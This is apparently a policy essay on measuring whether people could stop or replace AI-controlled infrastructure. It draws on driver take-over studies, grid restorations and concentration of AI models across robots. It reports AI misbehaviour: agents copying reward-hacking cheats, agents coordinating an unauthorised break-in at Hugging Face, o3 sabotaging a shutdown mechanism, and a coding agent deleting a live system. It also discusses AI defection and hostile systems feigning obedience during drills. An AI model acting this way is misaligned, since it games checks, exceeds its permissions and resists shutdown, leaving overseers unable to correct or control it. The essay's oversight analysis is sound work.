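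People also need to be able to tell whether an override worked. If the only evidence that a pump has stopped is a message from the AI that runs it, the operator is trusting the system they are trying to override. It would be useful to know how many machines have a separate gauge or camera that lets people check.

STPA identifies ways a system can fail but doesn't estimate how likely they are, so the percentages in the chain would have to come from tests and incidents. Barrett and colleagues also limit their analysis to a simple arrangement and leave systems with several AI agents for later work. The five links suit one water company better than a country where many AI systems act together.

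### What to count

Each link has at least one quantity that an organisation could record without much new equipment.

| Link | What to count | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | Minutes from the first harmful action to the first human alert | It leaves out problems that nobody found |
| Someone has authority | Staff on each shift who may stop the AI without asking anyone | They may hesitate for fear of blame |
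| The command arrives | Stop commands tested in the past year, and the share that reached every machine | Tests usually happen when communications are working |
| The machine obeys | Machines with a physical cut-off separate from the AI's software | Using the cut-off may require someone on site |
| The function continues | Hours of manual fallback sustained, trained operators per site, and the date of the last drill | Staff may have held the drill on a quiet day |

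California already sets standards for parts of this chain. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules the agency adopted in April, some of which take effect in stages. Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to manual override systems. Local emergency officials can declare a zone off limits, and companies then have two minutes to direct their vehicles to leave.

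These rules make clear who has authority and give the company two minutes to issue the instruction, but the last car could take much longer to leave the zone in heavy traffic. The state will also collect data on vehicles that become immobilised. If it also recorded how long each zone took to clear, it would have some of the best override data on any AI-controlled fleet.

California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, along with incidents in which a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. The record can't show how often a driver should have taken over but didn't, so a fall in takeovers could mean that the cars improved or that the drivers paid less attention.

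### How well people take over

Psychologists have measured how quickly people can take over a task from a machine. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, combined 129 studies of people taking over from automated cars. The mean take-over time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds.

People take longer when nothing seems urgent. Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017) measured how long 26 people in a driving simulator took to resume control at 70 miles an hour with no emergency ahead. The median was about 4.6 seconds when they were only watching the road and about 6.1 seconds when they had another task. The slowest response took nearly 26 seconds, enough time for a car at that speed to travel about 800 metres.

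Drivers can take back the wheel before they are ready to drive well. In another simulator experiment, *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. These drivers were already at the controls of a single car, whereas an operator who oversees 25 cranes must first find out which one needs help and what it was doing. Sites should therefore report how long it takes for 95% of their operators to be working properly, because an average hides the slow cases that matter most.

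Long reliance on automation also weakens some skills more than others. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments.

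Sixteen pilots is a small sample, but the pattern suggests that a drill at a water company should test whether staff can work out which valve to turn when the AI's display is off. Testing only whether they can turn a valve by hand would be easier and would probably give reassuring results.

People must notice a problem before they can take control back, and overreliance on automated advice can keep them from noticing it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some of them with an automated aid. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time. Students without an aid responded correctly to the same events 97% of the time.

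Professionals make similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions they were told came from an AI. The least experienced group was right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%. Both experiments suggest that 90% is a generous estimate of the chance that people notice a problem when the failing system is also the one that has to warn them. Neither shows that automated advice does harm overall, since correct advice may prevent more errors than wrong advice causes.

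### Waymo's freeway suspension

In November 2026, California ordered part of an AI-controlled fleet to stop. On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November, the Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

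Exercising authority was therefore the slowest step. Officers noticed the second incident immediately, but the state didn't restrict the permit until six days after the first. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the department had already imposed restrictions and corrective actions after similar incidents on 18 May. Waymo paused freeway rides that month and later resumed them, but the cars entered construction zones again. People had stopped the behaviour without fixing its cause, so the record should list recurrences separately.

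The order applied only in California, but Waymo paused driverless freeway rides everywhere it offered them. These were five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). One company's decision could therefore change what cars did in four states. Central control makes a fleet easier to stop, as long as its operators want to stop it and the cars respond to their commands.

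Rides on city streets continued. Waymo said it was still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, although KQED describes the California order as covering both testing and operation. The order may apply only to driverless tests, or the tests with specialists may have been in other states. California's restriction will stay in place until Waymo shows that it has an effective fix, and Potter reports that the department has set no timetable.

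The episode provides a fairly good measurement of how long a regulator took to act, but almost none of how fast the fleet followed Waymo's instruction, because the news reports don't give the number of minutes between the instruction and the last driverless car leaving a freeway. It is also weak evidence about what would happen in a defection, because Waymo cooperated and the cars didn't resist.

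### Stopping is easier than replacing

California could leave the restriction in place because other traffic didn't depend on Waymo. Passengers could ride on slower streets or take a car with a human driver. The decision would have been much harder if driverless vehicles had carried most of the region's food.

Suppose a city needs 10,000 tonnes of goods a day. Driverless trucks deliver 6,000 tonnes and human drivers deliver 4,000. The city can halt the driverless fleet in ten minutes, and it can find enough spare trucks and drivers to move another 2,000 tonnes a day. If it halted the fleet, deliveries would fall to 6,000 tonnes a day, or 60% of normal. If warehouses in the city hold 12,000 tonnes, they can cover the 4,000-tonne daily shortfall for three days. After that, people must accept shortages or turn the driverless trucks back on.

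The ten minutes measure the city's ability to stop the AI, and the 60% and the three days measure its ability to replace it. An index that recorded only the ten minutes would rate this city as highly as one with 600 spare drivers and a month of supplies. The most useful single figure may be the number of days the city could leave the AI off before the harm became intolerable. It reflects spare staff, stored goods and equipment that still works by hand, and it shows whether officials could credibly threaten to switch the AI off.

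Chin and colleagues observe that a farmer who can't cook will go hungry even after a great harvest. Controlling one step doesn't help people much if they don't control the next. The fallback figure should therefore measure what reaches the public, such as litres of water or tonnes of food, rather than how many machines staff can operate.

Whether people mainly need to stop an AI system or replace it depends on what the system does. For a police drone in peacetime, they mainly need to be able to stop it, since nobody depends on it to survive. With a power grid, replacement matters most because people need the electricity to keep flowing. An army at war needs both, because grounding its own drones may remove one threat but leave it defenceless against another. Averaging stopping times across sectors would therefore be a mistake.

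### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

The response to the cyberattack on Ukraine's grid on 23 December 2015 is a good example of operators falling back on manual control. Attackers took over the remote controls of three regional electricity companies within 30 minutes of one another and cut power to about 225,000 customers. According to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), one company lost 30 substations for three hours. The attackers also damaged equipment that operators needed to restart the system remotely.

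Staff drove to the substations and reconnected them. E&E News reports that crews could restore power by hand within six hours because the substations still had Soviet-era manual controls. The companies had kept this capacity largely because their equipment was old, so a measure of how modern the grid was would have missed it or even scored it as a weakness.

Two months after the companies restored the supply, a US government report found that they were still running their networks under constraints. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on the national power system as low, since the attack reached only a small share of Ukraine's electricity users. The case shows that manual fallback can work for a few dozen substations over a few hours, but it is weak evidence about whether a whole country could rely on it for several weeks.

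The size of the grid matters because crews have to travel to each substation. Suppose each crew needs an hour per substation, including the drive. Ten crews could restore 30 substations in three hours. A utility with 3,000 substations and 50 crews would need 60 hours, with the crews working without a break. Marty Edwards, then a US official responsible for the security of industrial control systems, told E&E News that some manual control is easier to maintain in one small region than across several states. The number of substations per trained crew would be a better indicator than the number of substations with a manual switch.

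Michael Assante, a security expert and co-author of the SANS analysis, also asked how operators would know that nothing harmful remained in their systems. Operators would face the same question after an AI defection, and it might be more pressing because the suspect software could be in every control room. Organisations should record how long it would take to check their control equipment and whether they keep trusted replacements.

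Some experts opposed returning to manual controls. Cris Thomas, a strategist at the security company Tenable, called it "a step backward" and preferred better patches and more secure code. That advice is reasonable against many hackers but less convincing for AI defection, where the trusted software could itself be the problem.

### Restarting a whole grid

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 tested recovery on a much larger scale, though it was not an AI failure. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the two grids collapsed in less than 90 seconds, at 12:33 p.m., and that more than 50 million people lost electricity. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, concluded in its final investigation that many interacting factors caused the blackout, including poor voltage control and a cascade of power stations disconnecting.

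Operators recover from a complete blackout through a black start, in which they start some power stations without electricity from the grid. Each station supplies a small island of customers, and operators then join the islands together. Spain had eight islands working by 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest. Portugal's transmission system was fully back at 00:22, roughly 12 hours after the collapse, and Spain's at 04:00, roughly 15½ hours after it.

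The recovery was quick for a blackout of that size, but heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that some stations designed for black starts failed to start and that communication problems hampered the restart. A list of stations with black-start equipment would therefore have overstated Spain and Portugal's ability to restart their grids that afternoon. One of the investigation's leaders wanted more tests of black starts and at least 24 hours of backup telecommunications, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*.

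Hydroelectric plants and power links with France and Morocco helped Spain and Portugal restore power after the 2025 blackout, according to *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* from ACER, the EU's energy regulator. A correlated defection could affect neighbouring countries at the same time, so grid operators should report how long a restart would take without help from neighbours. Spain and Portugal would presumably have taken longer without those links.

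A restart also has to last, so the number of hours a fallback keeps running is a better measure than the number of hours until power first returns. *The Cuban Electric Company Announces Restoration of National Power Grid* (Castillo, 2026) reports that Cuba's national grid collapsed completely twice in less than 48 hours before the state electricity company announced on 4 August 2026 that it had restored the system. Measuring only the time to the first restart would have recorded a success, even though the grid collapsed again.

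The Iberian blackout is also an argument against relying on people. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* reports that some conventional power plants relied on manual operations that delayed their response. heise reports that the experts want automation to replace manual interventions in the grid. A control room can't diagnose an unfamiliar collapse in ninety seconds, so adding staff with switches probably wouldn't have prevented the blackout.

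Power grids need automatic controls in the seconds when they are failing, but they also need a manual fallback so that people can restart them over the following hours. Like today's protection relays, the automatic controls don't have to use AI, so a grid could become faster and more automatic without depending more on AI. An override indicator should count simple automatic backups as well as people, provided that they work with the AI disconnected.

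### What a good drill would test

Drills are the most direct way to measure override capacity, but organisations can easily mistake having a plan for having practised it. E&E News describes a US review of nine utilities, all of which had detailed plans for recovering from a widespread blackout. The reviewers still suggested 102 pages of improvements, including more emergency start-up capacity and practical tests of the recovery strategies.

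The date of the last drill is a useful first indicator because it is easy to check and hard to exaggerate. Digital Substation's account of the Iberian investigation calls for mandatory black-start tests every three years, or sooner after significant changes to voltage-control or protection systems. The second condition is especially important for AI, because if a company updates its AI every month, a drill from two years ago may be little evidence that people can override the current version.

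Frequent small tests are also needed because a few successes are weak evidence of reliability. If a stop command works in all of ten independent tests, its true success rate could still plausibly be as low as 74%. Showing with 95% confidence that it works at least 95% of the time takes 59 successes in a row. A fleet operator could do that within months by testing different vehicles each day. A national grid operator can't stage 59 blackouts, so it would have to test individual stations and crews often and run larger exercises occasionally.

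The AI's obedience is the hardest part to test. If hostile AI systems behave well as long as rebellion would fail, as Karnofsky expects, they would also obey a stop command during a drill. Even a thousand successful drills would show only that the command reaches the machine, not that the AI would obey it once rebellion could succeed. Staff should therefore also practise using physical cut-offs that work without the AI's cooperation, and organisations should report those tests separately.

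An informative drill would switch the AI off on an ordinary working day, without warning staff, and leave it off long enough for tired staff to hand over to the next shift. The organisation would record when people noticed, who gave the order, how many machines stopped safely and what share of normal output staff sustained each hour. It could begin with one pumping station or warehouse, where mistakes would do limited damage. Inspectors should also check whether staff still relied on AI during the drill, because operators who run pumps by hand but use an AI's demand forecast haven't yet shown that they can work without AI.

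## How many machines depend on the same AI

The total number of AI-controlled machines matters less than how many of them could act together. A city that can run one pumping station by hand could still be overwhelmed if every station lost its AI on the same night. If a thousand robots run the same model and get their software from one update system, a flaw in the model or a harmful update could affect all of them within hours, whereas a flaw in one of a thousand unrelated controllers would affect only one robot.

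### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure is the largest share of a function's capacity that depends on one model, one supplier or one remote update system. These shares can differ widely. Suppose ten companies each supply 10% of a country's delivery robots, but six license the same AI model and all ten send updates through one cloud service. The largest supplier share is 10%, the largest model share 60% and the largest update share 100%.

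The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure market concentration, is the sum of every supplier's squared share. It is close to 0 if there are many tiny suppliers and 1 if there is a monopoly. Ten equal suppliers give 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. One supplier with 70% and three with 10% each give 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52, about the same as two equal suppliers. The index is also the chance that two randomly chosen units of capacity come from the same supplier.

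Concentration affects the risk even if every supplier is equally trustworthy. Suppose each supplier's AI has an independent 1% chance per year of turning against its operators, and people would lose if the AI controlling at least 30% of the capacity turned in the same year. If one supplier's AI controls 70% of the capacity, people would lose about once in 100 years. With ten equal suppliers, the AIs of at least three would have to turn in the same year, which happens about once in 9,000 years. But if six of the ten use the same model, and whatever makes the AI turn is in that model, the risk rises to about once in 100 years again. The index would still be 0.10 for suppliers, but 0.40 for models.

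Spreading capacity among suppliers would make incidents more frequent but much smaller. At least one supplier's AI would turn hostile in about one year in ten.

The index can be nearly the same whether or not one supplier dominates. It is 0.25 for four suppliers with 25% each, and about 0.25 for one supplier with 49% and 51 others with 1% each. Only the second market has a supplier above a 30% threshold, so the largest share is more useful as a warning. For both measures, supplier shares should be percentages of the function's total capacity, including machines that people run, as with the AI-controlled share.

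### Who makes the humanoids

Humanoid robots are one of the few kinds of machine with public figures for each supplier. Counterpoint Research (2026) estimates that Agibot shipped about 9,700 in the first half of 2026, or over 43% of the world total, and that Unitree shipped more than 7,000, or 31%. Galbot had about 5%, UBTECH 4.4% and Leju 2.9%. These shares give a Herfindahl index of about 0.29, roughly the same as a market split equally among three or four makers.

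The totals are disputed, but the two leaders' combined share is fairly consistent. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports a lower total of 19,100, with 8,400 from Agibot and 5,900 from Unitree, which again gives them about three quarters of shipments. But if the Chinese industry alliance's count of over 30,000, reported by ChinaTechNews, is right and the extra robots came from smaller makers, the two leaders' share would be only about 55%.

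The market may be getting more concentrated. The top five makers had about 73% of installations in 2025, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026), and 86% of shipments in the first half of 2026. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because a maker can ship a robot well before the customer installs it.

A maker's share of the whole market can also be very different from its share of the machines doing a particular job. Counterpoint estimates that 13% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, or about 2,900, went to manufacturing. UBTECH, whose customers are mostly manufacturers, shipped nearly 1,000 humanoids, or 4.4% of the total. If nearly all of them went to factories, UBTECH supplied about a third of the factory humanoids.

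A robot's maker does not always supply its AI. In June 2026, NVIDIA announced a humanoid for academic research that combines a Unitree body with NVIDIA's onboard computer and AI models (NVIDIA, 2026). A count of robots by maker would list it under Unitree.

### Which AI models robot makers share

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually start from a base model that already handles images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots or people doing tasks.

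Developers of open robot models rely on a fairly short list of base models. *VLM4VLA* (2026) compares the common ones, mainly Google's PaliGemma and Alibaba's Qwen-VL series. *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) lists four robot models built on versions of Qwen-VL: DexVLA, LingBot-VLA, VLA Foundry and InternVLA-A1. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) describes tests in which developers compared Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with two Google models. They chose Google's PaliGemma2, the only one of the three that succeeded in folding a shirt.

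Robot models from different companies can be built on the same developer's AI, which a list of brand names would not show. Unitree built its robot model *UnifoLM-VLA-0* on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B and tested it on 12 kinds of task with its G1 humanoid. NVIDIA (2026) tested a competing model, GR00T N1.7, on the G1 and on an Agibot robot. GR00T's reasoning part is another NVIDIA model, *Cosmos-Reason2-2B*, which NVIDIA made by further training Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-2B, according to the model's documentation. Unitree's and NVIDIA's robot models therefore both descend from Alibaba's models.

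The connection may not matter much, because the two Alibaba models differ in size and generation, and Unitree and NVIDIA trained them further on different data. It is an open question how often a flaw in a base model survives such training. There also don't seem to be public figures on how many working robots run either model. A test on a G1 doesn't show what software runs on the thousands of G1s already sold. Agibot is one of five companies that NVIDIA lists as adopting GR00T models, but it is also developing its own model, GO-3. It is therefore unknown what share of humanoids depend on the most widely used model.

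Google is building a similar network outside China. Boston Dynamics (2026) announced in January that it would work with Google DeepMind to put Gemini Robotics models in its Atlas humanoids. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* names Apptronik and Agile Robots as partners too and reports that more than 100 testers have access. If these trials become products, one model family could direct robots from several rival makers.

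Shared training tools could also cause different robots to fail in the same way. At least ten humanoid developers, including Agibot, Boston Dynamics and Figure, use NVIDIA's simulation tools. If a simulator misrepresented how people move, for example, robots from competing companies could make the same mistake near a person. Shared tools are a weaker link than a shared model, since each company also tests its robots in the real world.

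Regulators could get a much clearer picture by asking each supplier for the base model, its version and the company that last changed it.

### On the machine or in a data centre

Robots can run an AI model on board or connect to one in a data centre, and Google offers both. Its reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, is an online service. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a demonstration in which the model directed Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot to fetch objects, using Spot's own navigation and arm controls. Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 runs on the robot and can adapt to a new body with a few hours of data, according to The Robot Report. NVIDIA's GR00T can also run on board, on the company's Jetson computers.

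A company that runs the model in a data centre can change it or switch it off for every connected robot at once, and a robot's owner can block it by cutting the network connection. If the model runs on the robot itself, cutting the connection leaves the AI in control. But the robots are then less likely to change together, because some will install an update days after others.

Robots that run their AI on board can still share an update system. Leju, for instance, developed cloud-based training and software upgrades with Huawei Cloud, according to Robotics and Automation News. A useful measure would be the largest share of a function's capacity that one update system could change within a day. If a company sent each update to 1% of its robots and then waited a week, people could catch many faulty updates before they reached the rest. The delay wouldn't help against a flaw that stayed hidden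 for more than a week, or against an attacker who could turn the delay off.

### How AI agents influence one another

AI systems can also start misbehaving together without a new update, by copying one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents to study how cheating spreads. The agents worked on programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. Agents were instructed not to write code to get around a test and to report any task they couldn't complete.

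When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' work. The record showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each piece of code. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a more tightly controlled experiment, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96% for one OpenAI model and from 17% to 58% for another.

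An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but was 12% at the end when they posted warnings.

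These results may not generalise far, because about 80% of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model Vaid tested, never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so a mixture of models might slow the spread of cheating. In the networks, cheating stopped when the agents moved on to a second problem.

An incident in July 2026 showed that AI agents can work together on a large scale even when their developer means to keep them apart. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, helped investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated with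 one another and about 700 of those joined the attack.

More than one model took part. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and identifies an unreleased OpenAI model as the main participant. The number of machines that could act together may therefore exceed the largest share running any one model, especially if the machines can exchange messages. The figures are approximate because the investigation covered only one week and relied on AI agents to read much of the evidence.

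Both cases happened entirely in software, so they are limited evidence about robots and power stations. An agent can copy a few lines of code with almost no effort, but a robot that copied another's misbehaviour would also need a suitable body, the right tools, enough battery power and to be in the right place. Vaid's agents were also trying to pass a test, which is very different from trying to harm their operators.

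The experiments do show that testing one AI system alone can greatly underestimate how a group will behave. This applies to machines too if their AI systems read one another's messages or records. Researchers could test this with a fleet of warehouse robots that share a job log. They could add an entry showing that one robot skipped a safety check and the system still accepted the job, then count how many other robots skip the check. They could start in simulation and then use real robots in an empty building.

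### Why shared weights may not mean shared goals

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Two robots with identical weights can have different instructions, permissions and information, so they won't necessarily pursue the same goal or coordinate. If one is told to guard a warehouse and the other to deliver medicine, they might even get in each other's way.

The software evidence partly supports this objection. In Vaid's experiments, a model with the same weights cheated at a rate of 7% in one setting and 94% in another. In July, fewer than one in 25 of the agents OpenAI launched joined the attack. But many of the others may never have found a way to communicate, so we can't conclude that they would have refused. More than half of the agents that communicated joined.

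Local controllers are a further safeguard. When Google's model directs Spot, it can use only the functions that Spot makes available. A separate controller with a fixed speed limit could stop a robot from charging at someone, whatever commands the model sent.

Machines that run the same model can fail together without sharing a goal or exchanging messages. If a particular date or news event triggers a flaw in the model, every copy that encounters the trigger could misbehave at about the same time. Giving the copies different instructions would prevent this only if those instructions happened to affect the flaw.

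It would therefore be sensible to publish both the number of machines that run each model and the number through which a flaw in the model could directly do serious harm. Suppose 1,000 robots run one model. Staff must approve every action of 400 of them, and another 200 have separate controllers that keep them slow and inside a fenced area. A flaw could then do serious harm directly through the remaining 400. This second number is a better estimate of the danger today, but the total still matters because the owners could remove the approval step or loosen the limits within hours.

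## Turning the measurements into a warning

A government that collected all of these measurements would have dozens of figures but no obvious way to tell when to act. It could combine them into a single index, show them separately on a dashboard, or follow a rule based on the function whose loss would harm people most.

### Two countries with the same average

Suppose AI controls an average of 40% of capacity in each of two invented countries. In the table, "unrecoverable" is the share of capacity that people couldn't take back from AI within three days.

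| Function | Country A: AI-controlled | Country A: unrecoverable | Country B: AI-controlled | Country B: unrecoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 40% | 20% | 85% | 80% |
| Freight | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0% |
| Factories | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| Armed forces | 40% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Average | 40% | 20% | 40% | 20% |

An index that weights the four functions equally gives both countries the same score. But if every AI system defected, Country A would have 80% of its electricity after three days, while Country B would have 20%. Country A could keep hospitals and water pumps running by rationing power. Country B's freight and factories would soon fail as well, because fuel pumps, phone networks and machine tools need power, so the zeros in its last column are correct only while the electricity is on.

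Changing the weights can reverse the ranking. Country A scores 20% under any weights, because its four functions are equally exposed. Country B's score is 80% multiplied by the weight on electricity, so a weight of 10% gives a score of 8% and a weight of 50% gives 40%. A government could make Country B look safer than Country A just by giving electricity a weight below 25%.

Multiplying the figures instead of adding them reduces this problem. People in Country A would keep 80% of every function, so the geometric mean (the fourth root of the four figures multiplied together) is also 80%. People in Country B would keep 20% of one function and 100% of the other three, so their geometric mean is 67%. Country B now scores worse, but 67% still sounds far better than living on a fifth of the usual electricity.

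A dashboard would show Country B's 80% directly. It could also include figures that don't fit into an average, such as the largest share of a function that depends on one AI model. But nobody has to act on a dashboard. If it has thirty figures, some will nearly always be improving, and officials can point to those.

Under the third option, a government decides in advance how much of each essential function people need, and issues a warning if the amount they could keep without AI falls below that level. If people need at least half of their usual electricity, Country B fails and Country A passes, whatever the countries' other figures are. Weapons need a separate test because people may be unable to stop them. For example, the government could set a maximum for the share of armed drones that operators couldn't ground within an hour.

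This rule also has flaws. One wrong figure can set it off, and a country that could keep 55% of every function would pass, although losing 45% of everything at once would be a disaster. It seems best to use the rule to trigger warnings and publish the dashboard beside it, so that people can check the figure that caused a warning and see problems building up elsewhere. An index could show the public a trend, but it shouldn't be used to decide when to act.

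### How to build a composite index

In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose a composite index for a related purpose, tracking how AI shifts power among technology companies, governments, universities and civil society. The index is still a design, without data or weights, and it covers the power that groups of people have over one another, not the power of AI systems themselves.

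The design describes one group's power over another by its resources, its means of using them, which of the other group's actions it can influence and how strongly, and what each side gives up as a result. Much of this would also apply to AI-controlled machines. A count of robots covers only resources, while an AI's permissions are closer to means. Override capacity largely determines how much people would have to give up to refuse. Kim and colleagues list three common mistakes in measuring power: starting from an incomplete idea of it, treating it as only resources, and reducing it to one number.

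They follow ten steps from a handbook by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and their paper covers mainly the first, which is to define the concept. Several of the later steps would be difficult for an index of AI-controlled capacity:

- Someone has to fill in missing data. If an army won't disclose how many of its weapons AI controls, using the average of the other sectors would amount to guessing the most important figure.
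- The indicators may overlap. An index that included robots in use, robots sold and robots per worker would count many of the same machines three times.
- The figures need a common scale. If the country with the most robots scores 100 and the others score in proportion, every other score halves when the leader doubles its fleet. Shares of capacity avoid this because they already run from 0% to 100%.
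- The builders have to choose weights and then test how much the result depends on them. For Country B, weights on electricity between 10% and 50% give anything from 8% to 40%, and a single published score would conceal that range.

Kim and colleagues recommend settling such choices with a version of the Delphi method. Experts answer questions anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds until the answers stabilise. Anonymity helps when some participants are much more powerful than others, as they would be if generals and utility engineers discussed the same index. But even complete agreement wouldn't prove that the weights were right, since nobody has observed the event they are meant to help predict.

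### Warning signs in AI behaviour

Capacity figures measure what a defection could achieve. In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, use an intelligence agency method called Indications and Warning to look for signs that AI is slipping out of control. American analysts developed the method during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches, troop deployments and build-ups of equipment. They first listed worrying developments that might occur, called potential indicators, and then looked for evidence that these were occurring, called actual indications.

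For AI, the institute lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. The self-preservation indicator includes resisting shutdown. One indication of this is an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials.

All seven indicators are behaviours, so none would change if a country handed its whole grid to AI. The original method was broader, since the US military's definition of an indicator covers an adversary's capability, such as a build-up of equipment, as well as its intention. Adding an eighth indicator, a rise in the capacity that people couldn't recover from AI, would therefore be consistent with the method.

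The institute also defines warning levels from 0 to 5. It wants companies and policymakers to agree on responses before anyone needs them, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* describes the levels as a guide to when policymakers should intervene. But the scale doesn't specify who should do what at each level, so the last column of this table is only an illustration.

| Level | Evidence | Who might act |
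|---|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere | Regulators collect routine figures |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests | The developer investigates and reports what it finds |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator | Regulators find out which machines run the model, and their operators hold drills |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across several real uses | Operators require human approval for the model's riskiest actions |
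| 4 | Widespread incidents, with signs such as concealment and measurable harm | The government orders operators to disconnect the model from essential machines |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections don't work, and harm is on a large scale | Emergency services and the armed forces help run essential functions by hand |

Country B couldn't carry out the Level 4 response without losing most of its electricity, so its government would have to start replacing the AI on its grid at Level 2, while Country A could wait for more evidence. Governments should therefore respond differently to the same behaviour depending on how much capacity people can recover. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also warn that by Level 4 the AI may already be widely used and may act faster than people can respond.

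The levels need sharper definitions before anyone could attach compulsory responses to them. In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* placed three recent sets of incidents at Level 2. In one of these sets, it found unauthorised acquisition of resources, deception and manipulation together. But its scale lists two or more indicators in the same system as a sign of Level 3, so another analyst could reasonably have chosen that level.

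Other researchers have concentrated on the response. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, argues that governments should develop comprehensive emergency protocols. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates events that responders could manage at extreme cost from those they couldn't manage at all. For the unmanageable events, Gruetzemacher recommends restricting in advance what AI can attack. For the manageable ones, automatic circuit breakers would respond to accidents, and people would respond to a hostile AI in escalating steps.

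### What outsiders can detect

Governments may not have to rely entirely on what companies tell them. They could also use open-source intelligence, which is evidence collected from publicly available material such as company filings, satellite images and social media posts. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists to find out whether open-source intelligence could reveal AI systems operating outside human control. The paper concludes that it partly could, and rates 12 kinds of trace by how easily analysts could detect them and how much they would reveal.

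Two kinds rate highly on both counts. One is transcripts in which users show an AI disobeying or manipulating them. The other is AI output that doesn't fit the task, such as when the AI did far more than anyone asked or used very sophisticated methods for a trivial purpose. Traffic to the few companies that run the most capable models is also revealing, but it is harder to interpret because so many ordinary programs contact them. Activity around the clock reveals little because it is easy to imitate.

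Bollinger and colleagues found that the largest gap is between the tests that developers run before release and the harms that regulators examine afterwards. In between, AI systems work with old software that nobody tested them on, under operators who may not fully understand them. In December 2025, for example, an Amazon coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug decided to delete and rebuild a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Operators may also check less carefully as an AI proves useful, so monitors would need to record what people do as well as what the AI does.

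This gap is especially serious for physical capacity. Outsiders can detect almost nothing about an AI that runs in a utility's own cloud account or entirely on local hardware, and power stations and robots could use either arrangement. The most useful public evidence about these systems is probably procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings, which the study rates as easy to collect and moderately informative. These records can show that a port bought an AI control system, but not whether staff still approve its decisions.

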